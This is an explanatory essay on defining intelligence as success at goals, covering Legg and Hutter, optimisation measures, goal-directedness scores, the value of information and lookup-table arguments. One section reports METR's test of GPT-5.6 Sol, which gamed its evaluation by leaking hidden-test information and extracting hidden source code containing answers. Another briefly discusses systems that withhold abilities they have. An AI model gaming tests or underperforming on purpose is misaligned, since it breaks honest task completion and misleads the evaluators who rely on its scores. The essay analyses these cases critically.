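# Intelligence as success at goals within a game: relative definitions, prediction and action

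## What it means to define intelligence by success in a game

Intelligence has no standard definition. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens, and they disagree about whether it is one ability, several, or a score on a test. One family of definitions ties intelligence to success: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals. This idea appeals to people who study machines because it applies to a person, a dog and a program alike, and requires no theory of what happens inside them. But success depends on the setting. A chess champion may lose steadily at poker, so anyone who calls her intelligent because she wins at chess is judging her in one setting, usually without saying so.

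### What the definitions have in common

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions to find what they have in common. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. Some define intelligence as a faculty; Lewis Terman, for example, equates it with abstract thinking. E. Boring defines it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Robert Sternberg comes close to defining intelligence as success at goals, since for him it is a person's skill in attaining whatever she wants in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball.

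Legg and Hutter saw three features recur in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

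The collection supports this synthesis unevenly. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers (including Legg and Hutter's own), in two of the psychologists' thirty-five, and in none of the eighteen collective ones. Most of the others list capacities such as learning, reasoning and understanding. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent that could not plan or learn would fail in many environments, so their definition covers planning and learning without listing them, and it leaves room for capacities that humans lack. This argument is sensible for comparing a dog with a computer, and the case for the definition rests more on it than on agreement among experts. Legg and Hutter do not claim that any definition is objectively correct. P. Wang, whose definition is also in the collection, emphasizes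 adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, and a published reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, recommends only that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" excludes other things that help an agent achieve its goals, such as muscle or money. McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of different kinds and degrees, and he rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a given machine is intelligent. He also thought the definition was unsettled, because nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

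### Agents, policies, goals and games

All these definitions use a few terms that need defining. An agent is a system that selects actions. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to what it does next. Legg and Hutter write the policy as a function that takes the whole history of the interaction and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Game theorists call this a strategy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as a "programme of play". A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, but not how it chooses, which could be by calculation, habit or looking up a stored answer.

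A goal is a ranking of outcomes. In chess a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss, and where every move has a certain result, the ranking is all a player needs. Chance changes this. Suppose a player can force a draw, or can enter a sharp line that wins six times in ten and loses the other four. The ranking alone does not tell her which to prefer. She needs numbers, called utilities, whose sizes carry meaning. The expected utility of a policy p is then the average of the utilities, with each outcome x weighted by its probability under that policy:

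EU(p) = Σ Pr(x | p) × u(x)

With tournament scoring (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), the sharp line has an expected utility of 0.6 and the draw has 0.5, so she should gamble. If a draw is worth 0.8 to her instead, she should take the draw. She ranks the outcomes in the same order in both cases.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton pointed out that McCarthy's definition of intelligence leaves open which systems have goals, and he used the thermostat as a test case. His solution, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and summarised in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, is that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. The resident of a house does well to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, but the technician who repairs it does not. Economists similarly infer utilities from behaviour. In the tradition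 of Paul Samuelson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, so "agents maximise utility" is a tautology. This works for modelling markets but not for defining intelligence, because an agent can hardly fail at a goal defined as whatever it tends to bring about. Grading an agent by success requires a goal stated independently of what the agent does.

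In the broad sense that suits a definition of intelligence, a game is any situation with a player, permitted moves, information, and outcomes ranked by a goal. Game theorists usually use the word more narrowly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, formal game theory requires two or more players and leaves a person choosing alone to decision theory, which treats what happens to her as "moves of nature". The broad sense covers both cases, including a single player who faces only chance.

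Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game is of this solitary kind. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins her both coins, worth a dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, one head turns up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average, "always guess two" earns 25 cents, and guessing at random earns about 33. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads turn up in 64 per cent of the rounds and exactly one head in 32 per cent, so "always guess two" earns twice as much as "always guess one". "Always guess two" becomes the better of these policies once each coin's chance of heads passes two in three. A player who keeps count of the results and changes her guess when the coins look biased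 does reasonably well in either version. The dollar is what Legg and Hutter call a reward, a signal from the environment that shows the agent how well it is doing. Sutton, in an interview with AIhub, called reward the modern way to formulate a goal.

A thinking opponent, unlike a coin, can try to predict what a player will do, and this can change which choice is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second lies under a cliff where falling rocks have a 10 per cent chance of killing her, and the third has cobras that have a 20 per cent chance of killing her. If these are the only dangers, the safe bridge is best. But if an armed pursuer on the far bank tries to work out which bridge she will choose and waits there, the safe bridge may be the most dangerous.

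### Five conditions

With these terms a definition by success takes the form of a schema. The effectiveness of a policy is the expected utility it obtains in a specified game, compared with what other policies obtain there:

Effectiveness (p | goal, rules, information, resources, opponents)

Everything after the bar is a condition that someone must specify before the expression has a value. Under such a definition, "intelligent" is incomplete in the way "taller" is incomplete without "than whom". Chess shows what each condition contributes.

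- Goal: a cautious policy that steers every game towards a draw suits a player who needs half a point and ruins one who needs a whole point.
- Rules: if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, as Legg and Hutter remark, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers stepped in.
- Information: both players normally see every move, and a player who excels at this may do badly at a version in which each calls out moves without seeing the other's.
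- Resources: to beat a world champion largely by brute force, McCarthy estimated, a program must examine 200 million positions a second, which it cannot do on a slow machine.
- Opponents: an opening trap that wins in ten moves against a beginner can cost a piece against a master who knows the refutation.

Legg and Hutter combine the goal, the rules and any opponents into one object, the environment, so specifying the environment also specifies the test. They deliberately leave out limits on computation. Keeping the conditions separate instead lets one change a single condition and see whether the ranking of policies stays the same.

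### Strength, wealth, luck and consciousness

Things other than intelligence also produce success. The online essay *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* objects that a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would say the money had made her more intelligent. This objection succeeds against Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition taken by itself. The schema can accommodate it by counting money as a resource and physical strength as part of the permitted moves, since a strong arm makes actions possible that a weak one does not. To compare the intelligence of two agents, we hold these conditions equal and let only the policies differ. For example, a chess player who starts with an extra queen will win more often with the same policy.

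Another remedy is to divide success by the resources used. In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) defines intelligence as "optimization power", his term for the ability to achieve goals across a range of environments, divided by those resources. Legg and Hutter reject the division because they consider efficiency desirable but not part of what intelligence means.

Neither remedy settles where the agent stops and its resources begin. Charm or a good memory could count as part of either. McCarthy discusses a conjecture by the psychologist Arthur Jensen that all normal humans share the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy suggests are speed, short-term memory and the ability to form accurate, retrievable long-term memories. In a computer, all three would count as resources. If Jensen and McCarthy are right about people, equalising the resources of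 two human players would also remove the difference in intelligence that the comparison was supposed to reveal. Whoever sets up the comparison has to decide what counts as part of the agent, and for humans there may be no neutral way to do that.

Luck has to be handled differently. Someone who always guesses two heads with fair coins has one chance in 1,024 of being right five times in a row. If that happens, she keeps the five dollars, but her policy is still worth 25 cents a round. Grading policies by expected utility instead of actual winnings corrects for this kind of luck.

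Legg and Hutter describe a harder case. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player answers "Yes", she gets the note. If she answers "No", the questioner keeps it. He then moves on to the next note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player has settled on "Yes", but she does not know that the questioner will shoot her if she gives that answer in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has never noticed the pattern happens to say "No" and lives. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" was the intelligent answer and that the other player survived through "dumb luck", because intelligence means taking the actions one would expect to lead to success.

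Most readers will agree, but expected utility within this one game supports the opposite conclusion. The questioner's plan involves no randomness, so answering "No" in round thirteen is certain to produce the better outcome. "Yes" is better only on average across the many possible games that look identical for twelve rounds, in nearly all of which nobody has a gun. The same is true if we calculate from the player's own beliefs, because those beliefs are about which of these games she is in. Anyone who calls the survivor lucky is therefore already judging policies over a range of games and deciding how much each game should count.

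The definition leaves out consciousness. Legg and Hutter hold that awareness or understanding matters only so far as it changes measurable performance, and they accept the implications. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge table. If the table contains the replies a thoughtful speaker would have given, machine and speaker have the same policy in conversation and receive the same score. Block took this as a reason to doubt tests of outward behaviour, and R. R. Gudwin, another contributor to the collection, likewise wants to inspect a system's architecture before calling it intelligent. Even McCarthy complained that chess programs reach grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". The resources condition offers a partial reply, since no feasible memory would hold Block's table and the machine could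 not be built under any realistic limit. Legg and Hutter cannot use this reply because they leave resources out of their definition. Anyone who thinks the table would lack intelligence even if it did fit in memory will want a different kind of definition.

Two questions remain for those who accept this kind of definition. The first is whether the conditions can be removed. Legg and Hutter believe they can, and offer a formula that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. The second is whether success is ultimately a matter of prediction, so that the agent with the best forecasts would also be the best player in any game.

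## Goals and rules: what counts as winning and which moves are allowed

In the game of Nim, two players take turns choosing a heap of objects and removing one or more objects from it. Whoever takes the last object wins in one version and loses in the other, called misère. Both versions have the same moves, and neither involves hidden information or chance, so we can change the goal while keeping every other condition fixed.

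Suppose one heap holds 2 objects and the other holds 1, and it is Ann's turn against an opponent who makes no mistakes. She has three possible moves.

| Ann's move | What she leaves | If the last object wins | If the last object loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one object from the heap of 2 | 1 and 1 | Ann wins | Ann loses |
| Take the whole heap of 2 | 1 | Ann loses | Ann wins |
| Take the heap of 1 | 2 | Ann loses | Ann loses |

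If she leaves two heaps of 1, her opponent has to take one object and she has to take the last. If she removes the heap of 2, her opponent has to take the last object. If she takes the single object, her opponent can take one or both of the remaining two, whichever wins.

A player who always leaves 1 and 1 therefore has the best possible policy for one goal and the worst possible policy for the other. If Ann is mistaken about which version she is playing, she loses every time, even if she works out every line of play correctly, while somebody who moves at random wins one game in three.

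Taking the single object loses in both versions, but it is the only good move if Ann is teaching a child and wants the child to face a real decision. The other two moves leave the child nothing to decide. Each of the three moves is best for some goal, which makes it harder to infer a player's goal from her moves.

### Success in bits

Winning and losing are coarse grades. A finer one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, asks how small a target the agent has hit. We take all the outcomes that could have come about and find the share that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached. The measure is the number of times we would have to halve the whole to get down to that share:

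bits = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

With 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, an agent that reaches the best one scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The second-best outcome scores 9 bits, the 512th scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0.

The calculation needs a ranking of the outcomes. If we reverse the ranking, the outcome that scored 10 bits scores nothing. The calculation also needs a weighting of the outcomes, and here we assumed equal weights without justifying them. Ten coins on a table can show 1,024 arrangements of heads and tails. Suppose somebody wants all heads and gets them. Compared with a toss of fair coins, her result is worth 10 bits. If each coin lands heads four times in five, ten heads come up by chance in about 11 per cent of tosses, and the same result is worth only 3.2 bits. If the coins were already heads up before she arrived, it is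 worth nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats this weighting as a default distribution, which can represent what we expect if the agent does nothing or if it takes some default action. These can differ a good deal, and the outcomes themselves do not determine which one to use.

Yudkowsky thinks that people often choose a weighting without noticing. Adults compare a solution with what people ordinarily manage, not with random noise, so they give little credit to one that looks obvious, even though a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. He suggests that many people who saw no progress in AI were measuring this way, since programs that did far better than chance still did worse than "the village idiot".

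Luck can also raise the score. A single toss of ten fair coins that happens to give ten heads scores the full 10 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is again expected utility, applied to plans. Readers of his post also complained that the measure leaves out how many attempts a search takes and how hard it is. He answered that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of reaching it. For this reason he does not equate bits with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

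### The triviality objection

Yudkowsky raises a problem with the ranking himself. Somebody flips a coin thirty times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. How do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? If we rank it above all the others, whatever produced it achieved 30 bits, a one-in-a-billion success. The general form of this problem threatens any definition of intelligence as success at goals:

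1. A goal is any ranking of outcomes.
2. We may describe an outcome in as much detail as we like, up to the complete history of what a system did.
3. So for anything a system does, some ranking puts the history it produced above every other history, and its behaviour is optimal for that goal.
4. A system has whatever goals its behaviour is optimal for.
5. A system is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals.
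6. So every system is perfectly intelligent.

A stone on a hillside qualifies, since its behaviour is optimal for the goal of lying still.

The argument is valid, and its first three steps are hard to fault. Decision theory allows any consistent ranking, and nobody has a principled list of the details that an outcome may include. The weak premise is that a system has whatever goals its behaviour is optimal for. Economists who infer utilities from behaviour accept something close to this premise, but an examiner who states the goal before the test does not need it. She can correctly say that the stone is perfectly effective at lying still and completely ineffective at Nim, and neither result is a problem for her.

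A conditional definition therefore withstands the objection, but we can use it to grade a system only against a goal that somebody has supplied. We cannot use it to judge how well a stray dog or an unfamiliar machine achieves its own goals, because it does not identify those goals.

### When a system has a goal

Dennett's test, which Sutton applied to the thermostat, is whether attributing a goal to a system helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a numerical score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their simplest example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor runs left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be at either end. The researchers compare two forecasts of where the mouse will run. The first gives each direction even odds. For the second, they assume that the mouse is after the cheese and adjust its assumed competence to fit its behaviour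 as well as possible. The score is how much higher, on average, the log probability of the mouse's actual choice is under the second forecast than under the first.

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores ln 1 − ln ½, or 0.69, which is one bit. A mouse that runs to the cheese eight times in ten scores

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

or a little over a quarter of a bit. A mouse that runs at random scores nothing. Neither does a stone, since with only one thing it can do there is nothing for a goal to help predict. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result. Their number measures how closely behaviour is tied to a goal, and an agent can be closely tied to a goal by reliably defeating it.

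The example assumes that we already know which goal to test. When we don't, the researchers search a class of candidate utility functions and keep the one that predicts best. The choice of class matters a great deal, because if it contained a function tailored to every possible pattern of behaviour, any system that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score, and the triviality objection would apply again.

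A penalty for contrived goals is meant to prevent this. Yudkowsky proposes that stating a system's goal and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what it does by more than the length of that statement. The thirty coin flips fail this test because stating the goal "this exact string" requires writing out the whole string, which saves nothing. Orseau and colleagues similarly gave simpler utility functions more weight in their method for calculating the probability that a system is an "agent" and not merely a "device". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) reports that Orseau's group tested the method only in small grid worlds.

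A penalty on complexity does not rule out goals that are simple but silly, such as a coin that always lands heads having the goal of landing heads. Yudkowsky therefore adds that a description in terms of goals must also improve on the best description without them, and "the coin always comes up heads" is already as short as possible. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there. For example, a beginner playing a chess master can be nearly certain that she will lose, even though she can't predict any of the moves.

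This makes goals depend on the observer. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as we predict moving parts, and might not need the idea of goals to do it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score like the mouse's measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Much of their case depends on how finely we divide goals. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three goals predict the same run in the corridor.

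Further trials, such as swapping the cheese for bread, would distinguish some of these hypotheses. But no finite set of trials distinguishes them all, and the remaining differences can affect a grade. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a tennis player who may want to win or to win by a certain margin. If she wins by less than that margin, she has succeeded at the first goal and failed at the second. Appealing to prediction rules out absurd attributions, such as the stone's wish to lie still, but someone still has to choose among the several sensible ones that remain.

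### Measuring intelligence before goals

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid the choice by defining intelligence first and looking for goals afterwards. In *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* she objects to scoring every agent by one fixed utility function, since it would be a mistake to call a machine that fills the world with paperclips unintelligent because it makes so few staples. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also stresses that two agents can both be excellent at steering the world without steering it to the same place. Acquiring energy, however, would help both a paperclip machine and a staple machine, as well as agents with almost any other aim. Taylor calls such widely useful subgoals convergent instrumental goals, and proposes as a rough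 definition that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. One could then compare agents of equal intelligence and see whether the remaining differences in their behaviour resemble goals.

Taylor proposes a research programme, not a procedure for inferring a particular agent's goals from its behaviour, and she lists difficulties with it herself. An agent that wanted to die as quickly as possible would gather no energy, so it would count as unintelligent even if it pursued that goal cleverly. Impatient agents would also score lower, because they neglect to build up resources. One of her readers objected that such subgoals arise only in games with many turns, whereas intelligence should apply to any game. The objection seems right about Nim with heaps of 2 and 1, where Ann has one decision to make and nothing to accumulate, but can still play well or badly. Taylor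 replied that games with many turns matter more, which may be true, but it means that her measure covers fewer games. The measure also still includes a goal, even if most agents share it.

### Players who are not trying

An agent's own goal can differ from the examiner's even when both are clear. Imagine a child taking a matrices test, in which each item shows a pattern with a piece missing and offers eight pieces to choose from. She is bored and wants to go outside, so she ticks boxes at random and finishes in two minutes. She has done about as well as anyone could at her own goal, but no better than chance at the examiner's. He wanted to know how many items she would have solved if she had tried, and he can't work that out from either result.

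In Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's "ability" to achieve a goal has to mean what it would achieve if it took up the goal. A test score usually shows this only when the agent did take up the goal, but a very bad score occasionally reveals the ability too. On a test of forty such items, someone who guesses at random gets every item wrong about once in 200 attempts. If a child scores zero, the examiner should suspect that she is solving the items and then avoiding the answers, much as the mouse that always runs from the cheese must know where it is.

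Everitt and colleagues try to separate ability from willingness in AI systems. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt's team first estimates a system's capabilities in controlled settings. They then calculate how well a system with those capabilities could do in a larger task and compare this with what it actually does. A shortfall suggests that the system is not using abilities it has. The design is sensible, but it relies on the system having tried in the controlled settings. If it didn't try there either, it would look less able than it is.

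People who play games usually try to win, even when they have no lasting interest in winning. In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this striving play, in which the player temporarily takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. An achievement player, by contrast, wants the win itself or something that follows from it, such as prize money. Nguyen, who took up racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment, imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. He thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because lopsided games would be no fun. In party games such as Twister, the best moment comes when everybody falls over, but the fall is funny only if the players were really trying to stay up.

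Nguyen's refusal makes sense if his goal is a year of close matches, though it would be a blunder if his goal were to win as many games as possible. Someone who judged him only by his results on court would underrate him, but his reasons for playing don't by themselves explain why he runs so hard for the ball. The conditional definition can account for this by treating the match and the year as two games with different goals and the same player. It doesn't determine which of them he is "really" playing, and on Nguyen's account there is no single answer, since people can take on a temporary agency within their larger one.

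### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

Nguyen builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner wants to reach the finish line but does not take a taxi, although a taxi could get there faster. The rules alone determine whether a passenger who arrives first has succeeded. A recent test of an AI model shows how large an effect such a ruling can have.

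METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, grades them by a "time horizon", which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff first work out how long each task takes a skilled human. For most tasks, they pay professionals to attempt it and average the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts every task, usually six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that analysts then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent, so a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may finish them much faster.

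The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the measure is less reliable at long horizons. The current collection, which METR announced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

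Counting such attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to over 270 hours. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

The three calculations cover the same model behaviour and differ only in how they treat certain moves, yet the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would appear far ahead of Opus 4.6, although a fair comparison would also rescore Opus 4.6's cheating. Changing the task can have an even larger effect. METR's January 2026 note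 on the limits of time horizons reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Discarding the disputed attempts is not neutral, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model. This is why the interval is so wide. We would like to know how often the model would have solved those tasks without breaking the rules, but, as with the bored child, nobody observed that. METR judges that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

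### Limits and norms

Some rules limit what a player can do. For example, a chess program that rejects illegal moves makes it impossible to move a bishop like a rook. Other rules are norms, which a player can break but should not, such as the ban on taxis in a marathon or METR's ban on extracting the answer.

If all rules were limits, GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing wrong. The exploits were available, so they were permitted moves, and METR should have built a tighter environment if it wanted to exclude them. This view is right for some tests. A bank that hires someone to test its vault wants to know whether he can get in, so it should not disqualify him for using the ventilation shaft. METR, however, wanted to know how well the model does a certain kind of work. Copying out a hidden answer shows skill at finding answers, which is worth knowing about, but it does not show that the model could have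 done the work.

To grade agents under a norm, we have to specify how breaking it affects the result. Suppose a player wins 30 per cent of the time if she plays honestly and 90 per cent if she cheats, but forfeits the game if she is caught. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating wins with probability 0.9 × (1 − q), which exceeds 0.3 whenever q is below two thirds. With a lax referee, cheating is therefore the most effective policy, and under a definition based on success, the cheat is the more intelligent player. METR has a similar problem because it can mark down only the cheating it detects. It also believes that the exact wording of the task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the way the examiner explains the norm can change the score.

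Suits's marathon suggests a different treatment. The runner's goal is to reach the finish line on foot. A passenger who gets there by taxi has not run a marathon, so she has not won, even if nobody saw the taxi. The norm becomes part of the ranking, so every history that includes a forbidden move ranks as a failure, whether or not the move is detected. The cheat then has the worse policy, however lax the referee is.

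This seems the best way to build norms into a definition by success, but outcomes must then include how the player reached them. The same freedom in defining outcomes made it possible to invent a goal for the stone in the triviality objection. But the organisers of a marathon announce what will count before anybody runs, while the stone's goal is made up afterwards to fit what it did.

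## Information, prior knowledge and computing resources

When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted an expected answer from hidden source code, it broke a norm and gained information that METR had meant to withhold. Extra information improves a player's results whether or not the rules allow it.

Somebody tosses a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and covers it with a cup. A player who calls it correctly wins 1, and otherwise she wins nothing. If she cannot look, her best policy is always to call heads, which has an expected payoff of 0.6. If she can lift the cup first, she is always right and expects 1.0. The look is worth the difference, 0.4. The general rule, for any signal that bears on the outcome, is:

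value of information = best expected payoff with the signal − best expected payoff without it

A less able player can beat a more able one by having more information. Almost anyone can win at poker, for example, if she sees the other players' cards. To find out which of two players is more able, we have to compare them when both have the same information.

Suppose the player can't see the coin, but a friend glimpses it and tells her what he saw. If he is right 80 per cent of the time, she does best to repeat what he says, and his report is worth 0.2. If he is right only 55 per cent of the time, his report is worth nothing. Even when he says "tails", the coin is more likely to show heads (he says "tails" and it shows heads 27 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent when he says "tails" and it shows tails), so she should call heads whatever he says. A signal has value only if it can change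 what a good player does. A player who repeats this friend's report anyway wins 55 per cent of the time, but would win 60 per cent by always calling heads.

A player who hasn't looked at the coin is right to call heads, even on the four tosses in ten that come up tails, because we judge her decision by what she knew. But she can be responsible for how much she knows. If looking reduces her payoff by 0.1 and she chooses not to look, her payoff is on average 0.3 lower than if she had looked, and we can fault her for that even if her call turns out to be correct. When players can gather information themselves, doing so is part of the policy, and "equal information" has to mean an equal opportunity to get it.

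### When more information helps

Free information cannot lower the expected utility of a player who acts alone and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. She can still follow any policy that ignores the information, so her best policy with it is at least as good as her best policy without it.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a stronger result in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbled version of another if someone could produce it just by adding noise to the other, as when a second friend passes on the first friend's report and sometimes mishears. Blackwell showed that every such player does at least as well with the original as with the garbled version, whatever her goal and prior beliefs. He also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every goal, the second must be a garbled version of the first.

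Many pairs of signals are not related in this way. Suppose somebody draws a playing card, and one informant names its suit while another names its rank. A player who has to guess the suit should prefer the first informant, and a player who has to guess the rank should prefer the second. Who is better informed therefore depends on the goal.

Blackwell's guarantee also assumes that nobody else reacts to the information. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that free public news can leave everyone worse off. In a simple version of his case, one farmer's crop thrives only in a wet year and her neighbour's only in a dry one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The farmer who gets the right weather earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of her income, so risk is unpleasant, and without insurance each has an expected utility of

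½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

If the two farmers agree in advance that the lucky one will hand over half, each is certain of 50, and her utility is √50, or about 7.07. If they get a reliable weather forecast before signing, the farmer who is about to earn 100 has no reason to share it, so they make no agreement. Each farmer's expected utility, calculated before the forecast, therefore falls from 7.07 to 5, although the total harvest is the same.

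A farmer can't protect herself by refusing to listen to the forecast. If only her neighbour hears it, he will sign the agreement only in years when she has to pay him. The forecast does no harm if they sign before it comes out.

Even a lone player may need more than information. A player betting on whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is even has all the information she needs if she knows what π is, because the definition fixes the digit, but most people could only guess. The usual theory of the value of information assumes that players work out every consequence of what they know without needing time or memory. Real players need both, though a player with enough memory can sometimes store the answers instead of working them out.

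### Perfect play from stored answers

Ned Block's conversation machine is the extreme case of stored answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block holds that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers came up with any clever pun it prints.

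Block compares the machine to a man named Jones who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other. By "intelligent" Block means roughly that something can think or reason, not that it performs better than something else. Someone who uses the word only to compare performances can therefore agree with him about how the machine works inside and still give it a high score.

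Nobody could build the full table. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ exchanges for a one-hour conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

For some board games, however, researchers have come close to building such a table. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a proof that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, along with a program that never loses. Their computers started from the end of the game, listing every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, and recording whether each was a win, a loss or a draw. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Other programs then searched forward from the opening until every line of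 play needed for the proof reached the database.

Once ten or fewer pieces remain, the program can hold a draw by looking up the positions it could move to. Earlier in the game, it uses the stored part of the proof, which covers only about ten million positions, and searches for about two minutes when a position isn't stored. A table of the whole game would need 5 × 10²⁰ entries, which was impractical in 2007. Awari is a purer example of play by lookup, because other researchers had already computed the result of every position that can arise in it.

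Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. The program would have lost none, so by our schema it is at least as effective as Tinsley at avoiding defeat. But looking up a stored result does not seem intelligent. If tournament organisers dropped the rule that players must capture when they can, Tinsley would still have been a strong player, but many of the stored answers would be wrong.

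Pelczar does not share Block's intuition. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, he imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that looks up every response in a huge collection of spreadsheets, so that her body behaves just as it would have with her brain. He argues that the resulting system would have beliefs and desires and would be intelligent.

One objection is that nothing in the spreadsheets ever changes, so this being could not learn. Pelczar replies that the sheet in use depends on everything that has happened so far, so the being's responses do change with experience. He also imagines that, before he was born, a demon wrote down in a notebook every way his brain could ever respond. He argues that the notebook would not deprive him of a mind, even if the demon used it to move his brain from each state to the next. This makes it harder to say exactly what is wrong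 with a table. But Pelczar's argument doesn't help Block's critics much with checkers, because the checkers program cannot learn a new rule even in Pelczar's sense.

### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance. On his account, a finished program for one game is a product of intelligence but has none of its own. The intelligence behind the checkers program would belong to its makers, as Block would also say.

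Chollet's formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × G / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the examiner places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, each weighted by its probability, so a system that learns only some of the time gets a lower score.
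- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
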